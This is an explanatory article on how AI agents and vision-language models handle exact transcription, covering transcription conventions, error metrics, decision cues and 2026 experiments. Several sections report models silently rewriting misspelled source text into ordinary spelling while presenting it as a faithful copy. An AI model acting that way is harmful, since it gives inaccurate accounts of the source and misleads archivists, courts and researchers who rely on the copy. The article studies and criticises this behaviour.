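# Copying text with its errors intact: how AI agents handle transcription, quotation and legal text

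## What it means to copy a text with its errors

Copying a text with its errors intact means reproducing its misspellings, slips and outdated forms exactly as they appear in the original. Archives need such copies for letters and diaries, courts for testimony, linguists for student essays, and lawyers for contracts and statutes. People now give some of this work to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as file access or a web browser. These agents often correct or update the text without flagging the changes.

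A silent correction repairs an apparent error in the source without marking the change. Modernization replaces a spelling or form that was normal in its time with today's. Both can make a copy easier to read, but they spoil it for a reader who needs the original text. In over-historicization, the opposite fault, the copyist inserts forms older than any in the source.

### One line in three versions

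Take an invented line in the manner of an American letter of the 1790s:

> Wm. recieved the publick money on the 5th inst.

The text has a misspelling ("recieved"), a spelling that was normal at the time ("publick") and two abbreviations, "Wm." for William and "inst." for "of the current month". Three competent copyists could each copy it differently.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic | Wm. recieved the publick money on the 5th inst. |
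| Lightly edited | William received† the publick money on the 5th instant. († The source has "recieved".) |
| Modernized | William received the public money on the 5th of this month. |

A diplomatic transcription keeps the source's spelling, punctuation, abbreviations and errors. According to Driscoll's *Levels of transcription*, the strictest kind also keeps line divisions and variant letter forms, and leaves slips of the pen uncorrected. At the other extreme, a fully modernized version keeps the author's words but updates everything else, sometimes so heavily that Driscoll doubts whether it is still a transcription. The modernized line above already has that problem, because "of this month" replaces a word and not just its spelling.

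A copyist can't tell exactly what to do from the name of a transcription level alone. Menota's *Levels of text representation*, a set of definitions for medieval Norse manuscripts, has a "facsimile" level that keeps abbreviations and a "diplomatic" level that expands them and marks the expansion. So a copyist told only to make a "diplomatic" copy could reasonably write either "Wm." or "William" with the added letters marked. Driscoll prefers to decide separately how to treat each feature (punctuation, capitals, abbreviations, layout), which is also the safer way to assign the work.

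Archives differ on which features of the original a transcript should keep. Muhlenberg College, in its *Basic Transcription Guidelines*, wants every line of the transcript to match a line of the original. The US National Archives, in *Transcription Tips*, tells volunteers not to worry about line breaks, and the Newberry Library has them rejoin words split across two lines. All three insist on the original spelling. A common exception is the long s, an old form of the letter that looks much like an f. The National Archives wants volunteers to type an ordinary s, and the Massachusetts Historical Society, in its *Full Transcription Guidelines and Tips for Volunteer Transcribers*, also lists the letter as an exception to its rule against correcting anything. Verbatim fidelity therefore means that a copy matches its source, errors included, in every word and character that counts for the task,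 and somebody has to specify beforehand which ones count.

Even a strict copy of handwriting takes judgment. In *A System of Manuscript Transcription*, Vander Meulen and Tanselle (1999) define transcription as an effort to report precisely what the writer inscribed, as far as type allows. They point out that a badly formed character may resemble two letters, so the transcriber has to decide which it is. That judgment is about what the writer wrote, and it doesn't entitle the transcriber to correct it.

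### Four kinds of oddity

A strange word in a finished copy can have got there in four ways.

An error in a text may be the author's. The TEI (Text Encoding Initiative), which publishes guidelines for marking up texts in digital form, gives the example of a modern sentence with "the date's" where the writer plainly meant "dates". Printers also make errors. The Women Writers Project's *Errors in the original* gives the example of "ihside" for "inside".

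A word that looks misspelled may have been correct when the author wrote it. "Queane", for example, is a period spelling of "queen". For older texts, the Women Writers Project suggests a rule of thumb: if the spelling roughly matches the pronunciation, treat it as correct. For texts from about the mid-18th century on, its encoders may treat an irregular spelling as an error unless it appears elsewhere in the same text or in a historical dictionary. By that test, "publick" is clearly correct, and "recieved" is an error unless it is found to be well attested.

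An apparent error may be intentional. Novelists, for instance, spell dialect by ear. Mark Twain used his own system of typographical signs in personal letters, and *Transcribing the Source Text*, a chapter of a handbook for documentary editors, describes the long struggle by the editors of his papers to work it out. An editor who hasn't learned such a system can mistake its signs for carelessness.

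An error in a copy may also be the copyist's own. OCR-D, a German project on text recognition for historical printed books, gives the example of software reading "ſind" ("are"), spelled with a long s, as "fmd". A human volunteer can make the same sort of error by mistaking the long s for an f and typing "houfe" for "house".

An exact copy keeps slips, period forms and deliberate oddities because they are all in the source. The copyist corrects only mistakes introduced in copying. Driscoll holds that no distinction in textual scholarship is, or should be, more fundamental than the one between what is physically present in the source and what isn't. The rule also saves work, because a copyist can keep "recieved" without finding out whether it was an acceptable variant in 1790.

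The way to fix a copying mistake is to look at the source again. Guessing the correction from context is risky, because the same knowledge of the language that turns "fmd" back into a real word will also turn a "recieved" in the source into "received".

Readers want the errors because they use them as evidence. The University of Hull explains to archive users that exact transcription preserves features that might reveal something beyond a document's informational content. Four uses come up repeatedly:

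- Who wrote it: a scribe's errors can tell a good deal about the language spoken around that scribe, as the publisher Brill notes in its guidelines for *text editions*.
- When: writers and printers used the long s into the early nineteenth century, according to the National Archives, so its presence helps to date a page.
- How well the writer knew the language: a learner who writes "he go" and "she want" has probably not mastered one particular verb ending.
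- What a document legally says: the parties to a contract signed the words on the page, and a copyist who repairs one of them may hand the reader a different obligation.

One odd word seldom proves much about authorship, date or skill. These inferences depend on patterns, and a copyist who corrects a few errors per page can erase a pattern even if no single correction looks important.

### Marking an error without removing it

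A copyist who keeps an error may be blamed for it. The usual protection is to put [sic], Latin for "thus", after the word, as in "recieved [sic]", to show that the error is in the source. Editors of statutes use the note "So in original" for the same purpose. The Women Writers Project finds value in marking an error even when the editor offers no correction, since it removes one cause of confusion or distrust. Sometimes an editor can see that a reading is wrong without knowing the right one. A [sic] can mislead after a form that was normal when the text was written. The US Constitution provides that the House of Representatives "shall chuse" its Speaker, and a [sic] there may make the older spelling look like a mistake.

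A bracketed correction helps the reader more. One project on FromThePage, a platform where libraries and archives have volunteers transcribe documents, allows "werk [work]" and "Milwakee [Milwaukee]". The National Archives permits the same, or a separate tag with the right spelling, so that a search for the correct name still finds the page. The Library of Virginia reserves square brackets for text that is not in the original. This rule is useful because anyone can recover the source text by deleting the brackets and their contents, but it only works if the copyist represents brackets in the source some other way.

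An editor can use a footnote to point out an error without interrupting the line. The editor can leave "recieved" in the text and give the correction in the note, or print "received" and give the original spelling in the note. Driscoll says the second practice, with an asterisk on the corrected word, is common in printed editions. A reader of such an edition can still recover the error, but anyone who copies the passage without its notes loses it.

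A digital text can record both an error and its correction. TEI, a standard for encoding texts, marks the apostrophe error as `<choice><sic>date's</sic><corr>dates</corr></choice>`, and software then displays whichever form the reader wants. TEI has separate labels, "orig" and "reg", for spellings that were merely old, such as "sacryfice" beside "sacrifice" in a 16th-century text. It also lets editors modernize old spellings without marking each change, but the file's header should then list the types of change they made.

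Conventions differ on whether to mark errors. Muhlenberg College tells volunteers to keep the original spelling and not to add [sic], while some style guides let a writer correct an obvious misprint without noting it when quoting a modern book. *Transcribing the Source Text* recommends making a literal transcription first, even for an edition that editors will later emend heavily, because without one they can't easily keep a clear record of what they changed.

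### OCR, vision-language models and two error rates

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into machine-readable text. Handwritten text recognition (HTR) does the same for handwriting. The Library of Congress (2023) told its volunteers that OCR works best on clear, modern typefaces. Traditional OCR programs such as Tesseract and docTR identify characters from their shapes and rely little on which words are likely.

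A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input and can transcribe the text in them. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical design, in which a vision encoder turns the page image into numerical features, a connector translates those features into the form the language model uses to represent words, and the language model produces the text. The language model has a language prior, which is an expectation, formed before it received the page, of which words are likely. According to Lee and colleagues, traditional OCR has essentially no language prior.

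Evaluators score both kinds of system against a reference transcript, which a human has checked. They count the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate the output from the reference, and divide by the reference's length N:

> error rate = (S + D + I) / N

With characters as the unit, this is the character error rate (CER); with words, the word error rate (WER). The invented line has 47 characters, counting spaces and full stops, and 9 words. Suppose a system returns:

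> Wm. received the public money on the 5th inst.

Turning "ie" into "ei" takes two substitutions, and losing the k of "publick" is one deletion. The CER is 3/47, or 6.4%. Two words are wrong, so the WER is 2/9, or 22.2%. Now suppose another system returns:

> Wm. recieved the pnblick rnoney on the 5th inst.

Here the u has become an n (one substitution) and the m has become "rn" (a substitution and an insertion). These three character edits and two wrong words give the same scores as before, 6.4% and 22.2%, even though the first system tidied the text and the second misread it. A proofreader would catch "pnblick" at once but could easily miss "received".

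Editorial marks also distort the rates. An otherwise perfect copy that adds " [sic]" after "recieved" has six extra characters, which gives it a CER of 12.8%, twice the rate of either faulty copy. Evaluators therefore have to strip such marks before scoring or include them in the reference.

Published error rates do not all use the same formula. A plain CER can exceed 100% when the output contains many insertions, so OCR-D's benchmarks divide the number of edits by the number of edits plus correct characters, and do the same for words. OCR-D also trims punctuation from the ends of words, so a system that drops the full stop from "Wm." makes a character error but no word error. Lee and colleagues remove special characters before scoring. A system can therefore have a very low WER and still lose much of the punctuation.

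### What archives ask of volunteers

The difference between tidying and misreading is central to a comparison that FromThePage published after a genealogist asked whether volunteers might use AI to transcribe. FromThePage's *Is That Transcription Really Human?* (2025) distinguishes transcripts by their source:

| Made by | Spelling | Accuracy | Words it can't read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | Usually letter for letter | High, and improves as the volunteer learns the hand | "[illegible]", or a guess marked as one |
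| Traditional OCR or HTR | Letter for letter | Can be lower than a human's | Gibberish |
| Language model that reads images | Often regularized, silently | Uneven, especially in small words such as prepositions | A plausible word, with no sign of doubt |

This is a practitioner's judgment from October 2025, not based on counts, and models have changed since. Newer evidence supports the column on spelling but shows a less consistent pattern. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), an analysis of historical Uruguayan documents, includes a case in which the VLM Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" (a misspelling of the Spanish for "bees") but left "permamentes" (for "permanentes") alone. docTR kept the original misspellings and sometimes added recognition errors of its own. One of the VLMs, Surya, corrected less than the others. So a misspelling that survives in a VLM's transcript doesn't prove that the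 model copied the rest faithfully.

Archives' instructions are close to the human row of the table. The National Archives asks volunteers to type misspelled words as they stand and to write "[illegible]" where they can't make out a word. Human transcribers can also be tempted to improve a text. The Newberry Library tells its volunteers to resist the urge to modernize, and *Transcribing the Source Text* tells editors to switch off AutoCorrect before they start.

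Marking uncertain readings may matter as much as preserving spelling, since a marked gap sends the next reader back to the image and a fluent guess doesn't. The Library of Congress' *Can volunteers use AI to create transcriptions?*, updated in July 2026, reports that AI tools insert words that could fit a historic document when they should show uncertainty, and that these inventions range from one wrong word to entire lines. The Library doesn't forbid the tools, but it requires volunteers to check the result thoroughly before submitting it. It also warns that someone who lacks the skill to transcribe a document probably lacks the skill to check an AI transcript of it.

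## Deciding whether the errors should be kept

People who hand a text to an agent rarely mention its errors. "Type up this letter" could come from a historian who needs every error kept, or from a shop owner who wants them corrected before posting the letter. In most writing tasks, the agent helps by correcting errors. Someone who types "recieved" in a draft email wants "received", but the same correction would make an archive's copy inaccurate. The agent therefore has to work out whether to keep the errors, preferably before it starts writing.

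### Cues in the request and in the text

Six cues bear on the choice. They run roughly from strongest to weakest below, though the order is a matter of judgement.

An explicit instruction settles how to treat the features it covers. "Keep the original spelling" covers "recieved" and "publick" but not capitals or line breaks, so the agent has to infer how to treat those from the rest of the request. Only the people assigning the work can give such an instruction. If a typescript from the 1950s has "Typist: please fix spelling" pencilled at the top, an agent transcribing it should copy that note along with everything else. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives no authority by default to instructions inside quoted text, images or files. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for Claude models to treat instructions in a shared document as information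 and not as commands.

A standing instruction can make the decision harder. Suppose a company tells its agent to write correct British English, and an employee asks for an exact copy of an American letter. OpenAI ranks the developer's instruction above the user's, but also tells its models to consider the intent behind instructions. A company usually intends its house style for the sentences its agent composes, so the agent can follow it in its own remarks and still copy the letter exactly.

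The verb in the request is the next best evidence. A user who says "transcribe", "quote" or "extract" is asking for the source's words, while one who says "edit", "polish" or "summarize" is asking for new ones. Many requests use a verb that could mean either, such as "type up", "digitize" or "clean up". Cleaning up a scanned contract may only mean removing page headers and stray line breaks. OpenAI's example of a misunderstood task is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". An agent with only a vague verb to go on can fix the layout and leave the words unchanged.

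Some genres usually call for exact copying, whichever verb the request uses. Lee and colleagues say that legal documents, historical manuscripts and forensic work need literal transcription, and so do testimony and learners' essays. In any genre, it also matters who wrote the text. People who paste in their own job application want the errors gone. A manager who forwards a customer's complaint probably needs to know what the customer wrote, even if the manager never says so.

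The destination is a weaker cue because people often leave it out, or plan to edit the text themselves before sending it on. An archive, a court file or a research corpus suggests an exact copy, while a newsletter or slides suggest a corrected one. But a newspaper that corrects its reporters' copy may still print a ransom note exactly as written.

If the source already contains [sic] marks, an earlier editor meant to keep at least some of its errors. Those marks also make any new correction more misleading. A reader who sees "Milwakee [sic]" will assume that the editor marked the other oddities too, so if the agent changes "werk" to "work" two lines later, the reader will conclude that the writer spelled it correctly. However, the marks may apply to only part of a text, such as a quotation in a journalist's draft that also contains the journalist's own typing errors.

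The last cue is regularity. If a writer spells "recieve" eleven times and never "receive", the spelling is a habit, not a typo. That alone doesn't show that the requester wants to keep it, since plenty of people write "definately" in every email and would be glad to have it corrected. Regularity matters more when someone else wrote the text, or when the errors look deliberate. For example, a software team might keep a file of misspelled names to test whether its search engine can still find the right customer, and the test won't work if an agent corrects them.

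### A request with conflicting cues

A volunteer at a local history society writes, "Please transcribe the attached 1863 letter for our spring newsletter." The word "transcribe" suggests that the volunteer wants an exact copy, but they may want the errors corrected for the newsletter.

Before deciding which cue matters more, the agent can look for a reading that fits both. Here, a history society's newsletter may well print an old letter with its spelling intact, and someone who wanted the letter rewritten would be less likely to ask for a transcription. The agent should copy the letter exactly and add a note outside the text saying that it kept the original spelling and can supply a modernized version.

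If the volunteer had written "make this letter readable for our newsletter", both the verb and the destination would suggest modernizing the letter. The agent should then modernize it and say that it has done so.

### The choice as an expected cost

The cues rarely make the agent certain, so it needs to know how likely an exact copy must be before it should keep the errors. Let p be the probability that the requester wants an exact copy. Let C1 be the cost of correcting errors that should have stayed, and C2 the cost of keeping errors that the requester wanted corrected. If the agent corrects, it is wrong with probability p, for an expected cost of p × C1. If it copies exactly, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, for an expected cost of (1 − p) × C2. Copying exactly is the cheaper choice when

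> p × C1 > (1 − p) × C2

which rearranges to

> p > C2 / (C1 + C2)

With C1 = 20 and C2 = 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. Suppose the agent puts p at 70% for the history society's letter. Correcting then has an expected cost of 14 and copying exactly an expected cost of 0.3. These numbers are illustrative, and only the ratio of C1 to C2 affects the threshold:

| C1 : C2 | Copy exactly when p exceeds | Where such a ratio might apply |
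|---|---|---|
| 100 : 1 | 1% | A document that may become evidence |
| 20 : 1 | 5% | A family letter of some historical interest |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | A recipe for a friend |
| 1 : 4 | 80% | Slides that go on screen in ten minutes |

Wrongly correcting an error usually does more harm than wrongly keeping one, because a silent correction is hard to find. A reader can fix a stray "recieved" without the source, but can discover a wrong "received" only by comparing the copy with the source. A reader who can't get the source can't undo the correction. The two mistakes also often affect different people. The requester deals with a wrongly kept typo the same day, whereas a wrong correction may mislead a researcher who uses the collection years later and never dealt with the agent.

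C2 isn't always small. A typo on a printed poster can cost a reprint. A misspelled customer name, copied faithfully from an invoice into a database, can create a second record for the same person. (Correcting the name has its own danger there, since the agent may guess the wrong customer.)

An agent can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to ask the requester. Suppose the answer would settle the matter, and let Q be the loss from the delay and attention that asking requires. Without asking, the agent can do no better than choose the option with the smaller expected loss, so asking is worthwhile only if Q is less than the smaller of p × C1 and (1 − p) × C2. For the single letter, that is 0.3. With C1 = 20 and C2 = 1, it can never exceed 20/21, however unsure the agent is, because copying exactly is always an option and risks a loss of only 1. For a box of 400 similar letters, the threshold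 for copying is still 5%, but the possible losses are 400 times larger. At p = 70%, copying them all without asking has an expected loss of 120, while Q is about the same as for one letter. An agent should therefore ask more readily before a large batch than before a single page.

### What the developers' published rules imply

OpenAI and Anthropic both address literal and intended readings of a request, in terms general enough to apply to copying.

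OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording, but never to pursue goals that the instructions don't state or logically require. When the intent is unclear, the model should make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. An agent acting on a user's behalf should be cautious and minimize any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. A reader without the source can't reverse a silent correction, so this guidance favours the exact copy in doubtful cases.

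OpenAI asks for special care when users may have made a mistake in their message, such as leaving out a "not". An agent could misapply this guidance to copying, because people often paste the text they want copied into the same message as the instruction, and the agent could mistake errors in that text for the user's own. Even then, OpenAI asks the agent to confirm with the user before doing anything with serious consequences. It doesn't permit the agent to correct the text without telling the user.

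These rules come from the version of October 27, 2025. OpenAI revised the document again on August 18, 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions new material on teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, along with small edits, but no change in how models should weigh wording against intent.

Anthropic wants Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so substantive edits would be too liberal. Claude should also respect unstated standards, such as staying in the same programming language, and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked to fix, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. An agent that suspects errors in a source while copying it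 can likewise report them and leave the text alone.

Anthropic generally prefers cultivating a model's judgement to giving it strict rules, but makes an exception where mistakes are serious enough that predictability becomes critical. Archives and courts are in that position, so they have good reason to state a rule rather than rely on the agent to infer one from the genre.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, and the evidence on copying supports this. Lee and colleagues tested 15 systems in English, Chinese and Korean and found that VLMs rewrote imperfect text into something more plausible in all three languages. The uneven corrections that *When Low CER is Not Enough* describes in the Uruguayan documents are better evidence of how models choose what to correct. A model that repairs one misspelling and leaves another has no consistent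 policy of correcting or preserving errors. The models seem to correct word by word, without deciding how to treat the document as a whole.

This evidence is indirect because it concerns what models produce when asked to transcribe. A direct test of the cues would give models the same text with different verbs, stated genres and destinations, and count how many errors remained in each copy. Until someone runs one, it's unsafe to assume that an agent will notice that a text is going into a court file and adjust its copying.

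### Four ways to respond

An agent that is unsure what the requester wants has four reasonable responses.

| Response | If the requester wanted an exact copy | If the requester wanted clean text |
|---|---|---|
| Copy silently | Has it, but may suspect the agent of careless typing | Has to find and fix every error |
| Copy, and list suspected errors separately | Has it, with a guide to the oddities | Can fix the errors from the list |
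| Ask first | Has it after a delay | Has it after a delay |
| Deliver two versions | Has it, if the right file gets used | Has it, if the right file gets used |

Copying silently suits requesters who have asked for an exact copy and have a process for checking it. It also suits automated pipelines, where a program processes the agent's output and remarks serve no purpose. Anyone else who finds an odd word in the copy has to check the source to learn whether the word came from there or from the agent.

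A separate list removes most of that doubt. It can be as short as this:

> Line 1: "recieved" is in the source; probably "received".

The agent should keep its list of errors outside the copied text, in another file or after a clear break, so that nobody has to remove it later. The agent may list something that isn't an error, such as "publick" in a letter from the 1790s, but this does little harm because the text itself hasn't changed. Long lists are less useful, so in a diary with three hundred old spellings, the agent should describe the recurring ones once ("the writer regularly uses -ick for -ic") and list individually only the errors that might affect the meaning, such as an impossible date.

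A list can also give false reassurance. If an agent corrects "recieved" to "received" without detecting the change, the word won't appear on the list. The entries are evidence that the agent preserved those errors, but they are weak evidence about the rest of the page.

Asking is the surest way to learn what the requester wants, but it interrupts them, often over something they consider obvious. OpenAI tells its models to check the context for an answer before asking, and to replace trivial questions with a stated assumption that the user can correct. It also suggests starting work while asking, where feasible. For a batch of letters, the agent could copy the first page exactly, show one line both as written and corrected, and ask which version the requester wants for the rest. That question takes seconds to answer and is clearer than asking whether they want a "diplomatic" transcription.

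Some requests don't allow the agent to ask a clarifying question. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer wants code translated into another programming language, with nothing else in the output. The model is supposed to go ahead, and the sample answer states an assumption in a code comment. A plain transcript can't hold such a comment, because any note inside it becomes part of the copy. Developers of transcription pipelines should therefore decide in advance how to treat errors, or give the agent a second output field for its notes.

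Making two versions is worth the extra work when the text has two audiences. The history society might want an exact copy of the letter for its files and a readable one for the newsletter. The agent should make the exact copy first, save it, and correct a duplicate. If it made the corrected version first, it would have to put the errors back in, and might add some that the writer never made.

There is some evidence that writing the text out first also helps the correction. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (2025) compared having VLMs correct the spelling in images directly with having them extract the text first and then correct it. It found that extracting the text first improved most models' scores, perhaps because they could then draw on both the image and the written-out text. Small models such as QwenVL-3B and InternVL-2B did worse, probably because they coped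 badly with mistakes in their own extraction. The scores measure how well the models corrected the text, so they don't show whether the extracted text was an exact copy.

Saving two versions also lets people use ordinary file-comparison software to list every difference between them, so they don't have to rely on the agent remembering what it changed. The list won't show a correction that slipped into the exact copy at the start. People may prefer the readable file, pass it on and lose track of the exact one. File names such as "letter-1863-exact" and "letter-1863-modernized" make that less likely.

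For most uncertain requests, the best choice is to copy the text exactly and list the suspected errors. This causes little trouble whether the user wanted the errors kept or corrected, and it doesn't make anyone wait.

### Whether to correct by default

There is a serious case for correcting errors by default. Most people who give an agent a text want its errors fixed, and they don't think to say so because a competent assistant would fix a typo without being told. OpenAI tells its models to assume, without other evidence, that users have goals similar to those of an average reasonable person. A requester who finds "recieved" in a copy may also conclude that the agent can't spell, and then distrust the rest of the work or spend time checking it. On this view, archives and courts are a specialized minority who can be expected to ask for exact copies.

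The probability p that the requester wants an exact copy depends on the particular request. Among people who write "transcribe" or attach a handwritten letter, the share who want one is surely much higher than across all writing tasks, where most users may want clean text. That share doesn't need to be a majority. If wrongly correcting the text is 20 times as bad as wrongly keeping its errors, the agent should copy exactly even when four requesters in five want corrections, because p is then 20%, well above the threshold of 5%.

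Copied errors can look like the agent's own, but adding the sentence "Spelling is as in the original" outside the copy mostly solves this problem. Requesters then know that the errors are not the agent's, and anyone who wanted clean text can say so.

The case for correcting is much stronger where C1 is small. Someone who photographs a whiteboard after a meeting will probably never need to know that a colleague wrote "buget". If a wrong correction there does 1 unit of harm and a wrongly kept error does 2, the agent should copy exactly only when p exceeds 67%, so it will usually be right to correct. People who disagree about the default may be picturing different documents, such as a whiteboard and a witness statement.

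A defender of correction could propose that the agent correct the text and list every change. That answers the complaint about silent correction and greatly reduces C1 for a requester who reads the list. OpenAI likewise ranks a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. But the list is easily separated from the text once someone pastes the text into another document. Someone who has only the corrected text has lost the original wording and may not know that it ever differed, whereas someone with an exact copy can still correct it.

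## Why models rewrite what they are asked to copy

A model may return corrected text even when the request clearly asks for an exact copy. This can happen without any decision to edit, because the process that lets a language model write fluent sentences also biases its transcripts towards ordinary spelling.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on everything it has received and written so far, and the software picks one, often the most probable. When a vision-language model (VLM) transcribes a page, these probabilities depend partly on the image and partly on the language prior, which is what the model has learned about which text is likely. The prior favors "problem" over "prbolem" because "problem" is very common in training text and "prbolem" hardly ever occurs.

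### The image against the prior

Probability theory has a simple rule for combining two sources of evidence:

> final odds = odds from the image × odds from the prior

Suppose a page contains the typo "prbolem", an example from Lee and colleagues. Say the marks on the page favour "prbolem" over "problem" by 1,000 to 1, while the prior favours "problem" by 100,000 to 1. Dividing the larger ratio by the smaller gives odds of 100 to 1 for "problem", so the model writes the correct word even though the page clearly shows the misspelling.

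These numbers are invented, and the formula is only a model of the behaviour. Nobody measured these odds inside a system, and a VLM doesn't store two separate figures and multiply them. The formula is useful because it suggests when rewriting should be common. The other rows of this table use invented numbers too:

| What the page shows | Image favours the printed form | Prior favours the expected word | Likely output |
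|---|---|---|---|
| "prbolem", clear | 1,000 : 1 | 100,000 : 1 | "problem", by 100 to 1 |
| "prbolem", blurred | 10 : 1 | 100,000 : 1 | "problem", by 10,000 to 1 |
| "prbolem", very large and sharp | 10,000,000 : 1 | 100,000 : 1 | "prbolem", by 100 to 1 |
| "quite" where the writer meant "quiet" | 1,000 : 1 | 50 : 1 | "quite", by 20 to 1 |
| "xkpmewqi" in place of "standard" | 10¹⁵ : 1 | 10⁹ : 1 | "xkpmewqi", by 1,000,000 to 1 |

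If this account is right, models should rewrite more when the print is blurred or when the surrounding text makes the correct word more likely. They should rarely rewrite a string that no longer resembles any word. Traditional OCR, which has almost no prior expectation of what the text will say, should hardly rewrite at all. Experiments published in 2026 support most of these predictions, though some results don't fully fit.

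### The FaithC4 experiment

An ordinary OCR benchmark can't detect rewriting, because on a correctly spelled page the word a model expects is the same as the printed word. Lee and colleagues therefore built FaithC4, a set of 1,455 single-page documents (500 English, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean). They altered about 5% of the characters in each page of web text and rendered it in clean 9-point type. The altered text was the reference transcript, so restoring an original word counted as an error.

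They altered words of at least four characters in three ways:

| Alteration | What happens to the word | "standard" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble | The inner letters change places | sdanartd |
| Visual | Similar-looking letters replace the originals | stsndord |
| Random | Random letters replace the originals | xkpmewqi |

Chinese has no spaces between words, so the Chinese pages had only the visual and random alterations. The 15 systems were eight general-purpose VLMs, five VLMs specialized in OCR and two traditional OCR programs. The general-purpose models received a prompt to output all the text on the page, with no instruction about errors. Adding an instruction not to correct errors reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

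This is how much each type of system lost on the English pages, as percentage points added to its word error rate:

| Type of system | Points added to WER |
|---|---|
| Traditional OCR (Tesseract, docTR) | 0.11 to 0.72 |
| OCR-specialized VLMs | 0.10 to 3.42 |
| General-purpose VLMs, except Gemini-3-Flash | 0.59 to 6.90 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.01 to 0.23 |

Scores on clean pages did not predict this. Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose vision-language model, had a word error rate of 0.22% on unaltered English pages, slightly better than Tesseract's 0.31%. Scrambling added 2.29 percentage points to Qwen's rate and only 0.17 to Tesseract's, so Qwen then made about five times as many errors as Tesseract.

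Lee and colleagues conclude that the damage increases with the strength of a system's language prior. They infer that strength from the type of system rather than measuring it, and Gemini-3-Flash is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. It is a general-purpose model, but it did about as well as traditional OCR, and none of its errors on scrambled words restored the original word. It may rely more on the image than the others do, but the experiment can't show that.

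They also report the same ordering of system types in all three languages, although their figures don't fit it neatly. docTR can't read Chinese or Korean. In Chinese, the alterations didn't hurt Qwen3-VL-4B, while Tesseract lost up to 0.70 points. In Korean, random letters hurt Tesseract more than any VLM, but Tesseract already got 40% of words wrong on clean Korean pages.

In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) provide better support from other scripts. They rearranged the letters of clearly printed Ancient Greek and Arabic and compared five VLMs with two traditional programs. At the most severe setting, the median increase in character error rate was between 10.6 and 42.5 points for the VLMs and between 2.5 and 6.1 for the traditional programs. They caution that the VLMs may have had trouble reading unfamiliar letter sequences rather than repairing them.

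### How many words the models rewrote

In FaithC4, Lee and colleagues sorted models' errors on scrambled English words into four groups. One group, "rewritten", holds the outputs that match the original, unscrambled word. It accounts for 58.63% of the errors made by olmOCR-2-7B, an OCR-specialized VLM. In their text, however, they describe such figures as the share of all scrambled words that a model rewrote, and at one point they give a maximum of 65%, which is higher than any figure in the table.

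The 58.63% is a share of the errors, not of all scrambled words. The four groups add up to 100%, so they exclude words that the model copied correctly. The WER is also too low for the figure to be a share of all scrambled words. Scrambled words made up 7.3% of an English page, so rewriting 58.63% of them would have added about 4.3 points to olmOCR-2's WER. Scrambling added only 3.42 points across all types of error.

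To estimate how many words each system rewrote, multiply that share by the system's error rate on scrambled words, which a separate table gives:

| System | Error rate on scrambled words | Share of those errors that restored the original | Scrambled words rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | about 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | about 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | about 1.2% |
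| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 1.96% | 53.69% | about 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | about 0.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is approximate because the two tables may handle missing words differently, but rewriting was still much rarer on these pages than you would expect from the prose. An average English page had about 44 scrambled words, and olmOCR-2 restored roughly one of them.

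### Errors on words that nobody altered

The alterations also caused errors elsewhere on the page. On clean English pages, Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong. When Lee and colleagues scrambled some of the words, its error rate on the untouched words rose to 2.93%, or 7.3 times its baseline, the largest increase among the general-purpose VLMs. The rate for the specialized olmOCR-2 rose from 0.42% to 3.76%, about nine times its baseline. Error rates for the two traditional programs stayed between 1.2 and 2.7 times their baselines across the three alterations, and Gemini-3-Flash's rate rose to only 1.2 times its baseline under scrambling.

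Most errors fall on untouched words because they far outnumber scrambled ones. On an average page of 599 words, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rates imply about 16 errors on untouched words and fewer than 2 on scrambled ones. The added WER is therefore a poor measure of rewriting.

Lee and colleagues suspect that one mechanism produces both effects, because systems that rewrite more also tend to make more errors on the untouched words. But they classified errors only on the altered words, so the errors on untouched words could be substitutions, skipped lines or something else. Whatever the cause, finding a garbled passage on a page is a good reason to check the rest of the page too.

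### Changing the surroundings and the sharpness

FaithC4 keeps the print equally legible, so it can't show what happens as the print gets harder to read. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested this in *When VLMs Trust Context* by generating 781 pictures in which a sign or label has a typo and the scene suggests the correct word, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. A red outline marked the text, and the model was prompted to return only that text.

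All 15 models in the test rewrote some of the typos, even in clear images. The rates ranged from 8.45% to 58.51% of all pictures, with 8.96% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 12.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 19.46% for GPT-5.5. These rates are far higher than the FaithC4 estimates, probably because the typos were smaller and every scene contained clues to the correct word. Gemini 3 Flash restored no scrambled words in FaithC4 but rewrote 11.01% here, so its FaithC4 result doesn't show that it copies reliably everywhere.

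To isolate the effect of the scene, Cheng and colleagues painted everything outside the red outline grey and left the text untouched. All four models they tried rewrote much less:

| Model | Rewritten, full picture | Rewritten, surroundings greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.58% | 11.01% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.96% | 2.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.16% | 2.56% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.43% | 24.33% |

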